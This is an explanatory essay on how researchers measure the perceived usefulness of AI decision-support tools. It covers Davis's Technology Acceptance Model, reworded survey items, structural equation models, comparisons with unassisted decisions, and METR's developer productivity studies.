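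The survey did not ask players whether the tool was useful, though its label could lead readers to conclude that they found a poor tool fairly useful. The players' clicks suggest that they noticed how bad the advice was. The scoring may account for some of the apparent acceptance. Solans and colleagues describe the range as 0 to 40, but eight ratings from 1 to 5 cannot total less than 8, so the midpoint is 24. Suppose a player gives 2 for confidence, predictability, reliability and safety, and says she is somewhat wary, which also counts as 2 after reversal. If she gives 5 for speed and a neutral 3 for the other two items, her total is 21. That puts her in the moderate band even though she answered every item about trust negatively.

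Hoffman and colleagues also intended the scale for people with considerable experience of a system, whereas these players had used theirs for about three minutes. Solans and colleagues measured scores with and without assistance, so adding Davis's usefulness items would have let them compare how useful players believed the tool was with its effect on their scores.

### What makes a tool seem useful

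Since a tool can help people who are more accurate than it is, perceived usefulness must depend on more than perceived accuracy. Venkatesh and Davis (2000), in *A Theoretical Extension of the Technology Acceptance Model*, proposed a version of the model known as TAM2 to explain where the belief comes from. In TAM2, people compare what a system can do with what they need to get done. Three of the beliefs involved are especially relevant to advice:

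- Job relevance is the belief that the system applies to one's job.
- Output quality is the belief that it performs the job's tasks well.
- Result demonstrability is the belief that the results of using it are tangible, observable and easy to communicate.

TAM2 also includes ease of use, image (the belief that using the system raises one's status) and the subjective norm, which Davis originally left out. The model explained 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in perceived usefulness among 156 people in four organisations.

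Venkatesh and Bala (2008), in *Technology Acceptance Model 3 and a Research Agenda on Interventions*, combined TAM2 with a set of influences on ease of use, such as anxiety about computers, to make TAM3. They found that job relevance and output quality had no significant effect on usefulness separately, only in combination. Just after training, the relation was roughly:

effect of job relevance on usefulness = 0.04 + 0.37 × output quality

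Relevance had almost no effect when output quality was at the group's average, but its effect was 0.41 when quality was one standard deviation above that average. It makes sense that advice needs both relevance and quality, because a doctor who treats only adults gains nothing from a tool that gives excellent advice on children's infections.

Just after training, the subjective norm was the strongest single influence on perceived usefulness, at 0.40. Three months after the system came into use, its influence had fallen to 0.13. A usefulness rating collected soon after a demonstration may therefore depend heavily on what managers and colleagues think, which is not evidence about the quality of the advice. Venkatesh and Bala's study had 156 people in four organisations, two with voluntary and two with compulsory use, as did the test of TAM2. The match suggests that the two papers share data,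 in which case TAM3 is not an independent confirmation of TAM2.

Result demonstrability is difficult to judge when a tool gives advice. A factory supervisor can look at the schedule a system produces. A doctor who follows a tool's advice on which drug to prescribe can see that her patient recovered, but not whether the patient would have recovered on the drug she would have chosen alone. She may still agree that the results of using the tool are apparent to her.

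TAM2 would predict that the experienced doctor finds her tool useful even though it repeats what she knows. She would rate the tool as relevant, since she prescribes antibiotics every day, and its output as excellent. None of the three beliefs covers what the advice adds to her own knowledge.

In TAM3, Venkatesh and Bala included one measure that is not a belief, the ratio of the time each person took on a set of tasks to an expert's time. This ratio was unrelated to perceived ease of use just after training but was related to it one month and three months after the system came into use, so people's ratings of ease had come to reflect measured effort to some degree. They had no such measure for usefulness, and even output quality was the user's own rating.

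### Usefulness as a property of a user and a system

In *Opening the Black Box of PU*, Chesney (2010) proposed defining usefulness without reference to belief, as a property that a user and a system have together and only in relation to a goal. The pair is either useful or not, and researchers find out by measuring whether it attains the goal.

This definition explains how a junior doctor can find a tool useful, a specialist can find the same tool useless, and both can be right. It also requires the researcher to state what the tool is for. A hospital that wants prescribing to be better, not just faster, would have to set that as the goal and check the prescriptions.

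However, Chesney's measure does not show whether the tool helped to attain the goal. The experienced doctor and her redundant tool choose the right antibiotic, so the pair would count as useful, though she would have chosen it alone. Establishing whether the tool contributed requires a comparison with a no-assistance condition. The all-or-nothing definition also ignores the size of any improvement. If a tool raises a doctor's share of correct prescriptions from 70 to 80 per cent, the pair counts as useful if the goal was 75 per cent but not if it was 85, even though the improvement is the same.

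Davis treats usefulness as a belief, which still suits his purpose of predicting use, because nobody can measure after a short demonstration whether a tool has helped people reach their goals. But Chesney is right that a hospital deciding whether a tool improves prescribing needs evidence from results. Researchers need to measure both the belief and the results to identify doctors who overrate a tool.

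## How the questions are reworded for AI decision-support tools

Researchers can reuse Davis's items by replacing only the name of the system, for example by changing "electronic mail" to the name of an antibiotic tool in a statement about productivity. Researchers who study AI usually change more than the name. They may replace "job performance" with diagnosis or risk assessment, turn a statement about the present into a prediction, or cut the six items to three or even one. Some of these changes preserve the construct (the idea the scale is supposed to measure), but others lead doctors to judge something else, even if researchers still call the score perceived usefulness.

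| Possible wording | What the doctor judges | Is it Davis's construct? |
|---|---|---|
| The antibiotic tool improves my job performance | The tool's effect on her work | Yes |
| The antibiotic tool improves my choice of drugs | Its effect on one part of her work | Yes, but narrower |
| The antibiotic tool would improve my choice of drugs | An effect she expects | Yes, as a forecast |
| AI improves my job performance | Whatever products she has in mind | Only loosely |
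| The explanations help me understand the recommendation | Her understanding of the tool | No |
| AI could improve care in remote areas | A benefit to other people | No |

### Changing the system, the task and the tense

*Revisiting UTAUT for the Age of AI* (2025), a study of employees, replaces the system's name in the UTAUT items with "AI", as in "I find AI useful in my job." Davis's respondents all used the same electronic mail system, but "AI" could mean a chatbot to one employee and a fraud detector to another. A doctor might even think of the antibiotic tool when she rates usefulness and of the program that drafts her letters when she rates productivity. Changing only the name can also leave outdated items in place. The employees had to say whether they were scared that they could lose a lot of information "by hitting the wrong key", a worry that suits older software better than a chatbot.

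Replacing "job performance" with a particular task distorts the measure less. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) collected the questions from 82 user studies of AI explanations. One was whether a tool had improved the user's accuracy in grading spleen injuries. This question is narrower than Davis's, because a radiologist could say yes and still think that the tool made her job harder because it was slow. But it is still about whether a system improves performance, and it follows Fishbein and Ajzen's advice to match the question to the behaviour. It also has an advantage over Davis's question, because a researcher can compare the answer with the radiologist's actual grades.

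Another item in the collection reads "Explanations are useful to understand the reason for the system's prediction." Here, "useful" refers to understanding the system rather than doing the job better, so a doctor may agree with the item even if the explanations don't change what she prescribes. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues list it under both usefulness and understanding.

The tense of an item should depend on what respondents have done. *Evaluation of a Provenance Management Tool for Immersive Virtual Fieldwork* (2025) illustrates this with a digital lab book that has no AI in it. Participants had used the lab book only in an artificial exercise, so the researchers asked whether it "would increase" their productivity, as Davis had, rather than using "increases", the wording of a 2019 version by Lewis. They put the ease-of-use items in the past tense because participants could report how easy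 the lab book had been during the session. They also widened "job" to "job and research".

Shortening a scale can reduce its reliability only slightly. If one of Davis's usefulness items has a reliability of about 0.89, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 3 × 0.89 / (1 + 2 × 0.89), or 0.96, for three such items. This estimate applies only to his own closely related items. Researchers cannot calculate Cronbach's alpha for a single new item, because alpha is calculated from answers to several items.

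Single items do have the advantage of keeping different benefits separate. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), a pilot study of an AI assistant, physicians rated two statements on a daily form: that the assistant had saved them time that day, and that it had "helped you improve your clinical decisions today". A doctor could therefore report that it saved time without improving decisions. The second statement is still very broad, because its examples of improvement range from retrieving information to diagnosis and treatment. A doctor who looked up a dose and a doctor who corrected a diagnosis could both give it the highest rating.

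### People who imagine a tool

Many recent surveys ask about AI that the respondents have never used. Zhou, Hoda and Ling (2026), in *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*, surveyed 275 adults in Australia, whom they recruited through the research platform Prolific and social media. Five of their statements came under the headings of the Technology Acceptance Model:

| Heading | Statement, shortened | Agreed | Neutral |
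|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | AI could make services more accessible in rural or remote areas | 79.6% | 16.4% |
| Usefulness | AI summaries could save time for patients and carers | 76.4% | 18.2% |
| Usefulness | AI summaries would help me better understand my health information | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Ease of use | I could quickly learn to use AI-based healthcare tools | 83.3% | 12.7% |
| Ease of use | AI summaries would be easy for me to read and understand | 71.6% | 24.4% |

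Zhou and colleagues describe perceived usefulness as strong, but their three usefulness statements describe different benefits to different people. The statement about remote areas got the most agreement, but nearly three-quarters of respondents lived in cities, so most were judging a benefit to somebody else. Only the statement about understanding health information described a benefit specifically to the respondent. It got the least agreement, and a third of the sample chose the neutral answer. On a scale from −2 to +2, the three statements had means of 1.02, 0.91 and 0.52. Zhou and colleagues reported each statement separately, because of which readers can see a difference that a combined score of 0.82 would have hidden.

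Earlier in the survey, the respondents had read two short summaries of an invented consultation, one by a doctor and one by an AI, without learning which was which, and 70.9% preferred the AI's. This gave them something concrete to go on, but they had never relied on such a summary after an appointment of their own. Of the respondents, 75.6% also agreed that AI tools may omit or misrepresent important information. People can evidently expect a tool to be both useful and unreliable, so a high usefulness score does not mean that they have overlooked the risks.

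Surveys also ask professionals about tools they can only imagine. *Expectations of Intensive Care Physicians Regarding an AI-Based Decision Support System* reports a survey of 171 physicians about a planned tool for deciding when to take patients off continuous dialysis. About 70% favoured AI tools that would help them in practice, and almost the same share said they did not use AI in their clinical work. *Attitudes, perceptions, and factors influencing the adoption of artificial intelligence* reports that about 75% of healthcare professionals in Saudi Arabia agreed that AI could improve clinical performance, but only 37% thought their organisations provided adequate resources and support for it.

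A usefulness score from people like these measures what they hope for from a kind of technology. It can help a developer decide what to build, which was the purpose of the intensive care survey. It is weaker evidence about any particular product than Davis's forecasts, because his participants had at least seen the program they were rating.

### People who try one in an experiment

Participants in a short experiment have seen the tool's advice, but they often do not do the job the tool is meant to support. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people accept an AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. In 20 of them, the participants were crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, or other laypeople. The tasks included approving loans, deciding on student admissions and prescribing drugs.

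The phrase "useful in my job" makes little sense to a crowd worker who is playing a doctor for half an hour, so Raees and Papangelis define usefulness in these studies as the benefit or support people felt the AI gave them in completing the task. This is reasonable to measure, and researchers can compare it with how well the same people did. But a layperson may find advice on drugs very helpful when a specialist would find it obvious, so the score does not show how useful hospital staff would find the AI.

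The experimenter also chooses the cases, which may affect the score. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues cite two studies in which people found explanations more useful on harder cases and one in which people found them less useful. If the test cases include more difficult infections than a doctor normally sees, her rating may not reflect how useful the tool is in her usual work.

Some experiments come closer to real work. A simulation with the chatbot GutGPT recruited clinicians, and an experiment on sepsis treatment used whole published scales from TAM3. Even then, the score depends partly on who takes part. In *The Impact of Healthcare Professionals' Characteristics on the Evaluation of Clinical Decision Support Systems*, professionals from several countries rated a tool called iCARE. Those who were more open to new technology or more comfortable with it rated the tool as more useful. If enthusiasts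 are more likely to volunteer for such a test, a hospital that relies on the result will overestimate how useful the rest of its staff will find the tool.

### People who use one at work

A clinician who uses a tool at work can judge it on her own patients and at her usual pace. Herter, Khuc and colleagues (2026), in *Usability and Usefulness of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support Software*, surveyed primary care professionals about a tool they had used in treating urinary tract infections, a case similar to that of the doctor and her antibiotic tool. They judged the software's usefulness from what happened in their own consultations.

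Users' opinions of a tool can change with experience. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) surveyed staff at a research organisation at two points in time about Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software. It reported usefulness and ease of use separately for scientists and administrators. Repeating the survey can show whether first impressions last, and separating the results by role can show whether the tool suits one kind of work better than another.

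The main weakness of a workplace score is that it may leave out the times people chose not to use the tool. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes AI Consult, a tool for clinicians at Penda Health in Kenya. Eight months after its introduction, clinicians had used it at least once in 47% of visits. In interviews, clinicians said it was valuable for diagnosis, history taking and treatment plans, but a fair number bypassed it when they felt confident about the patient's complaint.

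A question about how useful the tool was today would miss the visits in which a clinician chose not to use it. The DR. INFO form, for example, asks physicians about "using DR. INFO today". A physician who used the assistant for one difficult patient and not for twenty easy ones could truthfully give it the top rating, and a reader could easily take her answer about that one patient to be about all 21.

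### What the arrows in a structural equation model show

In *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare*, Westerbeek, de León and van Weert (2026) surveyed 3,915 people from a panel that represents the Dutch population to study what kind of person finds AI useful. Respondents rated the statement that "more automated decision-making in healthcare will be helpful" from 1 to 7. The mean was 3.51, a little below the midpoint of 4, while the matching statement that it will be risky had a mean of 4.82. The statement about helpfulness does not specify a tool, a task or who would benefit, so it differs greatly from Davis's construct.

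The researchers analysed the answers with structural equation modelling, as Adams and colleagues had. The method starts from a diagram in which arrows run from some variables to others. Each arrow has a path coefficient, which is how much the second variable changes with the first when the other variables pointing to it stay the same. The diagram and its coefficients imply a correlation between every pair of variables. Software adjusts the coefficients until the implied correlations are as close as possible to those in the data. As in confirmatory factor analysis, a large remaining difference between the implied and actual correlations is evidence against the diagram.

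Westerbeek and colleagues measured helpfulness with one question, whereas Adams and colleagues had inferred each belief from several items. Any random error in the answer to that one question therefore remained in the helpfulness score.

Familiarity with AI had the largest coefficient for helpfulness, 0.184. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread. People who were one standard deviation more familiar with AI, or about 1.7 points on a seven-point range, rated automated decisions about 0.3 points more helpful. Confidence that physicians can tell AI-made from human-made content had a coefficient of 0.122. Knowledge of AI and use of chatbots for health information had coefficients below 0.05. People more familiar with AI also saw slightly more risk, so their opinion of it was not simply better.

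The direction of cause is as uncertain here as it was in Davis's survey, since people who already expect AI to be helpful may read more about it and so become familiar with it. An invented example with three variables shows why a good fit cannot settle the matter. Suppose familiarity and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.6, and helpfulness and willingness to use AI have a correlation of 0.5. Three diagrams are possible:

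- Familiarity → helpfulness → willingness. The implied correlation between familiarity and willingness is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30.
- Willingness → helpfulness → familiarity. The implied correlation is again 0.30.
- Familiarity ← helpfulness → willingness. It is still 0.30.

All three diagrams fit a correlation of 0.30 perfectly, so the researcher would have to choose between them on other grounds, while a correlation of 0.50 would mean all three are wrong. A survey taken once can therefore provide evidence against a diagram and show which answers go together after adjusting for others, but it cannot show which way an arrow should point. A variable missing from the diagram could also influence both answers. Westerbeek and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and education, but an interest in technology might raise both familiarity and perceived helpfulness. A habit of ticking high numbers, which is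 one source of common method bias, might do the same.

The Dutch model's fit was acceptable by the usual standards but not close. Its RMSEA, an index of mismatch, was 0.074, where up to 0.08 is acceptable and below 0.05 is ideal. Its CFI, which compares the model with one in which the variables are unrelated, was 0.911, where 0.90 is acceptable and above 0.95 is ideal. The researchers reached these figures after revising the model with modification indices, which estimate how much adding a particular link would improve the fit. Such revisions can fit a model to chance patterns in one sample. The survey is the first of six planned waves, so the team will be able to test the revised model on new answers and see whether people who become more familiar with AI later find it more helpful.

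Westerbeek and colleagues' results for helpfulness do not support their conclusion that trust in healthcare professionals drives perceived helpfulness more than trust in the technology does. Their model has no measure of trust in the technology. The item about physicians concerns their ability to recognise AI content, and its coefficient is smaller than the one for familiarity.

### How often researchers measure usefulness

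Of the 82 healthcare studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, 27 covered usefulness. In two of these, participants raised it themselves. Researchers measured it in the other 25, and in 19 of those they used fixed-answer questions such as rating scales. Most of the 82 research teams wrote their own questionnaires, and almost none repeated a question from an earlier study. Some used the TAM or UTAUT scales, but the reviewers did not count how many.

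An improvised question can be better than Davis's for a particular purpose. In one study of eye disease, clinicians rated whether the AI's prediction gave them useful information beyond the clinical information they already had. That question would distinguish an experienced doctor who learns nothing new from the tool from a junior doctor who does, and none of Davis's six items does so directly. But when every team writes new questions, nobody finds out how reliable they are or whether a score of 4 in one hospital means the same as a 4 in another. Small samples make this worse, and 21 of the 41 studies that used only quantitative methods had 16 participants or fewer.

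Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues define usefulness as whether an explanation helps the user achieve a goal, so the figure of 27 is also not a count of studies that measured usefulness as Davis defined it. They sort questions by content, whatever the original researchers called them. They put a statement that the system "enhances the effectiveness of managing risks of my patients" under relevance to the task, though it closely resembles one of Davis's items. They put the question about accuracy in grading spleen injuries under the user's perceived performance, and a statement about making decisions faster under efficiency.

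According to the review, only 7 of the 27 studies also measured how well people performed the task with the system. In the other 20, whether people found the explanations useful can't be compared with how well they performed.

Raees and Papangelis found ratings of usefulness or helpfulness in 4 of their 22 experiments, and all four also measured the accuracy of people's decisions. This may not reflect better practice, because the review accepted only experiments with objective measures of reliance, which excluded studies that used ratings alone. Showing that an AI improves decisions also requires comparing people's accuracy with and without it. The review lists four experiments that measured the AI's effect on accuracy, but none of them asked about usefulness. The comparison would often have been possible, since people in 20 of the 22 experiments gave their own answer before seeing the AI's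 advice.

Researchers can also state the comparison in the question. In one of the healthcare studies, respondents rated whether a system with explanations would help them reach a more accurate diagnosis "than the one I would provide without the use of the tool".

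## What it means to judge an AI helpful compared with no assistance

When a question ends "without the use of the tool", respondents have to compare using the tool with not using it. Most usefulness items don't require this comparison. A doctor can find an antibiotic tool useful because it is quick, looks up doses and reassures her at the end of a shift, even if she prescribes no better with it than she would without it. If the tool does improve her decisions, it might do so too rarely to justify its price to the hospital.

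Davis's final six usefulness items imply a comparison but don't specify it. A tool that "improves my job performance" must improve it relative to something, but a doctor may be thinking of last year, the printed guideline or a colleague who has no such tool. Two of Davis's first 14 usefulness statements did name the alternative: that the job would be difficult to do without electronic mail, and that electronic mail let people do more work than would otherwise be possible. Neither is in the published scale or concerns the quality of the work.

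People give different answers when asked whether an AI was helpful and whether it improved their performance. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, recruited 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by judging from video whether blood vessels in mouse brains are flowing or stalled. After working with an AI that recommended answers, 54% of those surveyed said it was helpful, but only 34% felt it had improved their ability to find stalls. At least a fifth of them therefore found the AI helpful without believing it had made them better at the task.

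### Comparing a decision with one that never happened

Let Y(1) be the quality of a decision when a person has the AI, and Y(0) the quality of the same decision when she does not. If a decision is simply right or wrong, each is 1 or 0. Decision benefit is the average difference over a set of cases:

decision benefit = average of [Y(1) − Y(0)]

A case scores 1 if the AI turns a wrong decision into a right one, -1 if it does the opposite, and 0 if the decision is equally good with or without the AI. Researchers could also measure decision quality as a grade or a cost, provided they choose the measure in advance.

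A doctor who says that an AI tool helped is comparing the decision she made with the one she imagines she would have made without it. She cannot observe both, because once she has read the recommendation, she cannot treat that patient without having read it. Statisticians call the results with and without the recommendation, Y(1) and Y(0), potential outcomes. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to compare people with and without AI advice.

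People can misjudge either half of the comparison, the work with the AI or the work without it. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, asked one group of people to predict how long short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, would take with and without a chatbot, then timed other people doing the tasks. The predictions for working alone were close, at 99 seconds against an actual 93.7. With the AI, people expected the tasks to take 43.3 seconds, but they took 86.2. The predicted saving was 55.7 seconds, while the actual saving was 7.5, too small to distinguish from chance. For mental effort, people judged working with the AI correctly but overestimated the effort of working alone.

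Those were forecasts, but experience with the AI did not correct them in a further study. Yu and colleagues had some participants do two tasks with the AI and others do them alone, then let everyone choose whether to use it for two easy tasks. Those who had already used the AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the rest. They were also more likely to believe that it was faster, although it had been about 10 seconds slower on easy tasks. These participants had experienced Y(1), the outcome with the AI, but not Y(0), the outcome without it.

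### A hundred prescriptions

In a hypothetical example, a doctor prescribes for 100 patients. Alone, she would choose the right drug for 70 of them. The AI's advice leads her to correct 5 of her 30 wrong choices and to change 8 of her 70 right ones to wrong ones.

| | Right with the AI | Wrong with the AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 62 | 8 | 70 |
| Wrong alone | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| **Total** | 67 | 33 | 100 |

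She gets 67 right instead of 70. The decision benefit is (5 − 8)/100, or −0.03, a net loss of three good prescriptions.

At the time, the 13 changes feel much the same to her. In each case she had one drug in mind, read the recommendation and found it more convincing. She notices all 5 rescues, perhaps because the tool pointed out something she could confirm in the patient's notes. She notices only 1 of the 8 harms, when a patient comes back no better. She therefore counts 5 rescues and 1 harm, and reports a net gain of 4. Her report is honest, and she correctly remembers everything she saw. If she had taken every change for an improvement, she would have reported a gain of 13.

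Suppose the laboratory tells her which of her prescriptions were right. She learns that 33 were wrong, but she would have got 25 of those wrong without the AI. Unless she remembers her first choices, she cannot identify the other 8, which she changed from right to wrong because of the AI. If she wrote down each first choice before looking at the recommendation, she can fill in the table and arrive at −3. She can therefore use outcome feedback to correct her estimate only if she also has a record of what she would have prescribed without the AI.

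Even a doctor's first choice, recorded before she sees the AI's advice, only approximates what she would decide without the AI. If she knows that advice is coming, she may think less carefully about that choice, which would make the AI look more helpful than it is. She may also be reluctant to change a choice she has written down, which would hide some of the AI's potential benefit.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, built a card game that gives players nearly all of this information. Players see 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guess whether a card picked at random from the pile is red or black. They then see an AI's estimate, may change their guess, and finally see the card with a reminder of both guesses. In surveys, players chose one of three answers: they had won points by changing their guess, they had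 lost points by changing it, or the AI had not changed their guess. At the end, they said whether they would have gained fewer, more or a similar number of points "without the AI".

Luck can still mislead players. If 60% of the pile is red, red is the better guess but loses four times in ten. A player who switches from black to red and then sees a black card will truthfully report that changing her guess lost her a point. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore compared guesses with the more common colour in the pile, not with the card drawn. They calculated how often players corrected a wrong first guess and how often they kept a right one.

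For the doctor, these rates are 5/30, or 17%, and 62/70, or 89%. The AI corrects 17% of her wrong choices and spoils 11% of her right ones, but she still does worse with it because she makes 70 right choices and only 30 wrong ones on her own. To help her, the AI would have to correct her mistakes at more than 70/30, or 2.3, times the rate at which it spoils her right choices. For a specialist who is right 90% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 9. Inkpen and colleagues found the expected pattern. With an AI that was right 75% of the time, the weakest players improved from 51% to 67% and the middle group from 68% to 74%, while the best stayed at 88%.

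The same players also got feedback without having a first answer to compare it with. They worked with the AI in two stages and saw the correct answer after every video only in the first. The AI was right 75% of the time in both stages, but players rated its performance 2.45 out of 5 after the first and 3.32 after the second. Growing familiarity may explain some of the rise. Feedback made the players harsher but probably no more accurate, since they rated the AI below themselves after the first stage even though it was right more often than they had been alone.

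### Four ways to set up the comparison

How much a rating can reveal depends on what the person has experienced and on what the researcher has recorded.

| Design | What the person has experienced | What the researcher can calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after AI use only | Work with the AI | No decision benefit |
| Both conditions for each person | Work with and without the AI, on different cases | A benefit for each person, if order and difficulty don't distort it |
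| Separate randomised groups | One condition or the other | An average benefit for the group |
| Ratings case by case | The AI's part in one decision at a time | Rescues and harms, if there is a record of first answers and correct ones |

The simplest design is to ask people once, after they have used the AI. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), 455 people rated three statements adapted from Davis: that the AI reduced the effort of making the decisions, that it "helped me improve my decision-making", and that it was useful overall. The second statement implies a comparison with working alone, but when its rating is averaged with the one about effort, the result may not show whether people thought the AI improved their decisions.

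People who have worked in only one way also have nothing to compare it with when they rate it. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), which tested several kinds of decision aid on separate groups, makes this point about its own questionnaire and suggests that each participant in future studies try more than one.

Inkpen and colleagues had every player work both with and without the AI. Average accuracy rose from 66% alone to 73% with the AI. Half the players saw one set of videos without the AI and another with it, and the other half had the sets reversed, so that easier videos would not produce the gain. But everyone worked alone first, and the 40 videos with feedback came between the two stages that the researchers compared. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from practice, though the players already knew the game. An advantage of this design is that researchers can compare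 each person's opinion of the AI with that person's results. Players who had improved rated the AI as more helpful than players who had got worse did.

Randomly assigning people to separate groups avoids order effects. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), people who had no AI helper got 78.0% of their classifications right. Four other groups had a helper that gave different kinds of explanations or none, and they averaged between 79.0% and 82.5%. Only the two best groups were clearly more accurate than the people working alone, by about 1.4 and 1.8 correct answers out of 40. These differences show how much the helper improved accuracy on average, but no participant could know from her own session whether it had improved hers.

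Ratings from separate groups are harder to compare than scores. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) asked clinicians at Penda Health in Kenya, some with the AI Consult tool and some without it, whether the clinic's electronic records system changed the quality of care they delivered. A strength of this design is that nobody had to imagine working in the other group. But a clinician without AI Consult may have compared the records system with paper, while one who had it may have compared the system with its earlier version. A higher rating in the AI group would show that its clinicians thought better of the system, which could be true even if the care was the same.

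Researchers can also randomise which cases come with advice, so that the same person decides some with it and some without. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this with bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit cash or may go free on a signature. In about half of roughly 1,900 hearings, the judge received a recommendation from a scoring formula based on age and criminal history, which is much simpler than current AI. The judge agreed with the formula in about 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation and in 75.5% after seeing it, but the share of wrong decisions did not measurably change.

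When a judge demands bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved if released on a signature, so researchers cannot directly count how often the judge wrongly demanded bail. Random assignment lets them compare these mistakes with and without the recommendation. Suppose that 700 of every 1,000 people would behave well if released on a signature, and that the judge releases 600 of those 700 without the recommendation and 620 with it. The judge has then wrongly demanded bail from 100 people without the recommendation and 80 with it. Researchers cannot know the figure of 700, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, so the difference is 20 whatever the figure is. They can then add the mistakes they can observe, which are the releases of people who went on to offend.

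When people rate an AI after each case, they don't have to judge a whole session from memory. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists read scans themselves and then rated an AI's output on statements such as "The AI's suggestions improved my final decision." They gave lower ratings to a statement that the AI had found something they initially missed, and explained that they had missed nothing. They could be right, but they would also believe this if they and the AI had missed the same finding. They also reported that the average time to read a scan and write the report fell from 26.25 to 13.13 minutes, so the AI could be very useful to them even if it never changed a diagnosis.

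People's ratings of an assistant in each case do not by themselves show whether it was better than no assistant. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), people doing a time-critical task marked whether an assistant's alerts had been helpful in each scene. Those with one version marked the alerts as helpful in 92.9% of scenes, and those with another did so in 83.8%. The gap is evidence that people preferred the first version. But people may mark an alert as helpful when it tells them something they were about to notice, so the 83.8% is not evidence that the second version was better than no assistant.

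### More value, or only more speed

The most direct way to learn how much people think AI adds to their work is to ask them to estimate it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a survey in May 2026 of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. Their median answers to three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI. The median answer to a fourth question, about speed, was 3 times.

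In one question about value, METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. In another, it asked them to imagine that their team had to replace them with people who had the same skills but no AI: "how many copies of you would it need to hire?" METR designed a third question, about a fraction of the value, to mirror the one about months, so someone who would need two months without AI should answer a half. The answers did not match that well. Small changes in wording moved the median so much that a figure such as "twice as productive" means little without the question that produced it.

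METR expected the answers about speed to be higher, because AI changes which tasks people take on. An academic might spend a tenth of her week using AI to build a website that would have taken her 30 times as long by hand, and do the rest of her work at the usual pace. Her speed for the week would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times her usual speed. But she would not have built the website without AI, and if it matters little, the value of her week's work has hardly changed. The same problem affects estimates based on records of work. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times for seven METR staff on the tasks they did with an AI coding tool, and treats those figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain.

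Respondents were fairly consistent. METR removed only 10 of 359 responses for contradictions and similar faults, and answers to the different value questions were moderately correlated. But consistent answers can all be too high, and a high Cronbach's alpha doesn't rule this out either. Seven people claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

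METR's own staff gave lower estimates of AI's value than any other group. They would have known of METR's 2025 trial, in which developers overestimated how much time AI saved them. METR leans weakly towards the view that this knowledge made the staff's estimates more accurate, but the staff may have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well. If knowing about the trial did lower their estimates, then what people have read about AI affects how much they say it helps them, apart from their own experience of using it. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply, so the medians do not describe technical workers in general.

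### When people will not work without it

An experiment with a no-assistance condition would avoid these problems if people agreed to take part. METR began one in August 2025 as a follow-up to its earlier trial. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trusted the results. The 57 participants, who were experienced open-source developers, submitted tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use.

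For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, METR reports "a speedup of -18%", meaning that tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI. The confidence interval ran from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

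The larger problem was that the data left out some tasks that developers did not want to do without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR they had withheld tasks for this reason. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has four tasks that each take 5 hours alone and 4.5 with AI, and one that takes 20 hours alone and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total time from 40 hours to 20, or by 50%. If the developer withholds the long task, the experiment would measure a cut from 20 hours to 18, or 10%.

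Some developers declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran AI agents on one task while working on another, and had trouble saying how long each had taken. METR concluded that it had probably underestimated the real gain, but could not say by how much.

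A reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, supports that view. TFD estimated a speedup of 6% over all the tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers therefore seem to have had some ability to predict where AI would help. If so, AI would probably have helped more than average on the tasks they withheld.

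Refusing to work without a tool is stronger evidence of perceived usefulness than a rating of 7 on a questionnaire, because the person gives something up by refusing. But refusing also removes the cases that would show whether the person is right about the tool. A hospital comparing prescriptions with and without its antibiotic tool could have the same problem if doctors kept their hardest patients out of the study.

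METR has since tried a design that nobody has reason to refuse. In its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using one of two randomly assigned AI models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Because the task was set in advance, participants could not withhold tasks they would hate to do without AI. But everyone had an AI, so the result only compares two tools. If the older model had halved people's speed compared with working without AI, which is unlikely but this design cannot rule out, people with the newer model would still be slightly slower than people with no AI.

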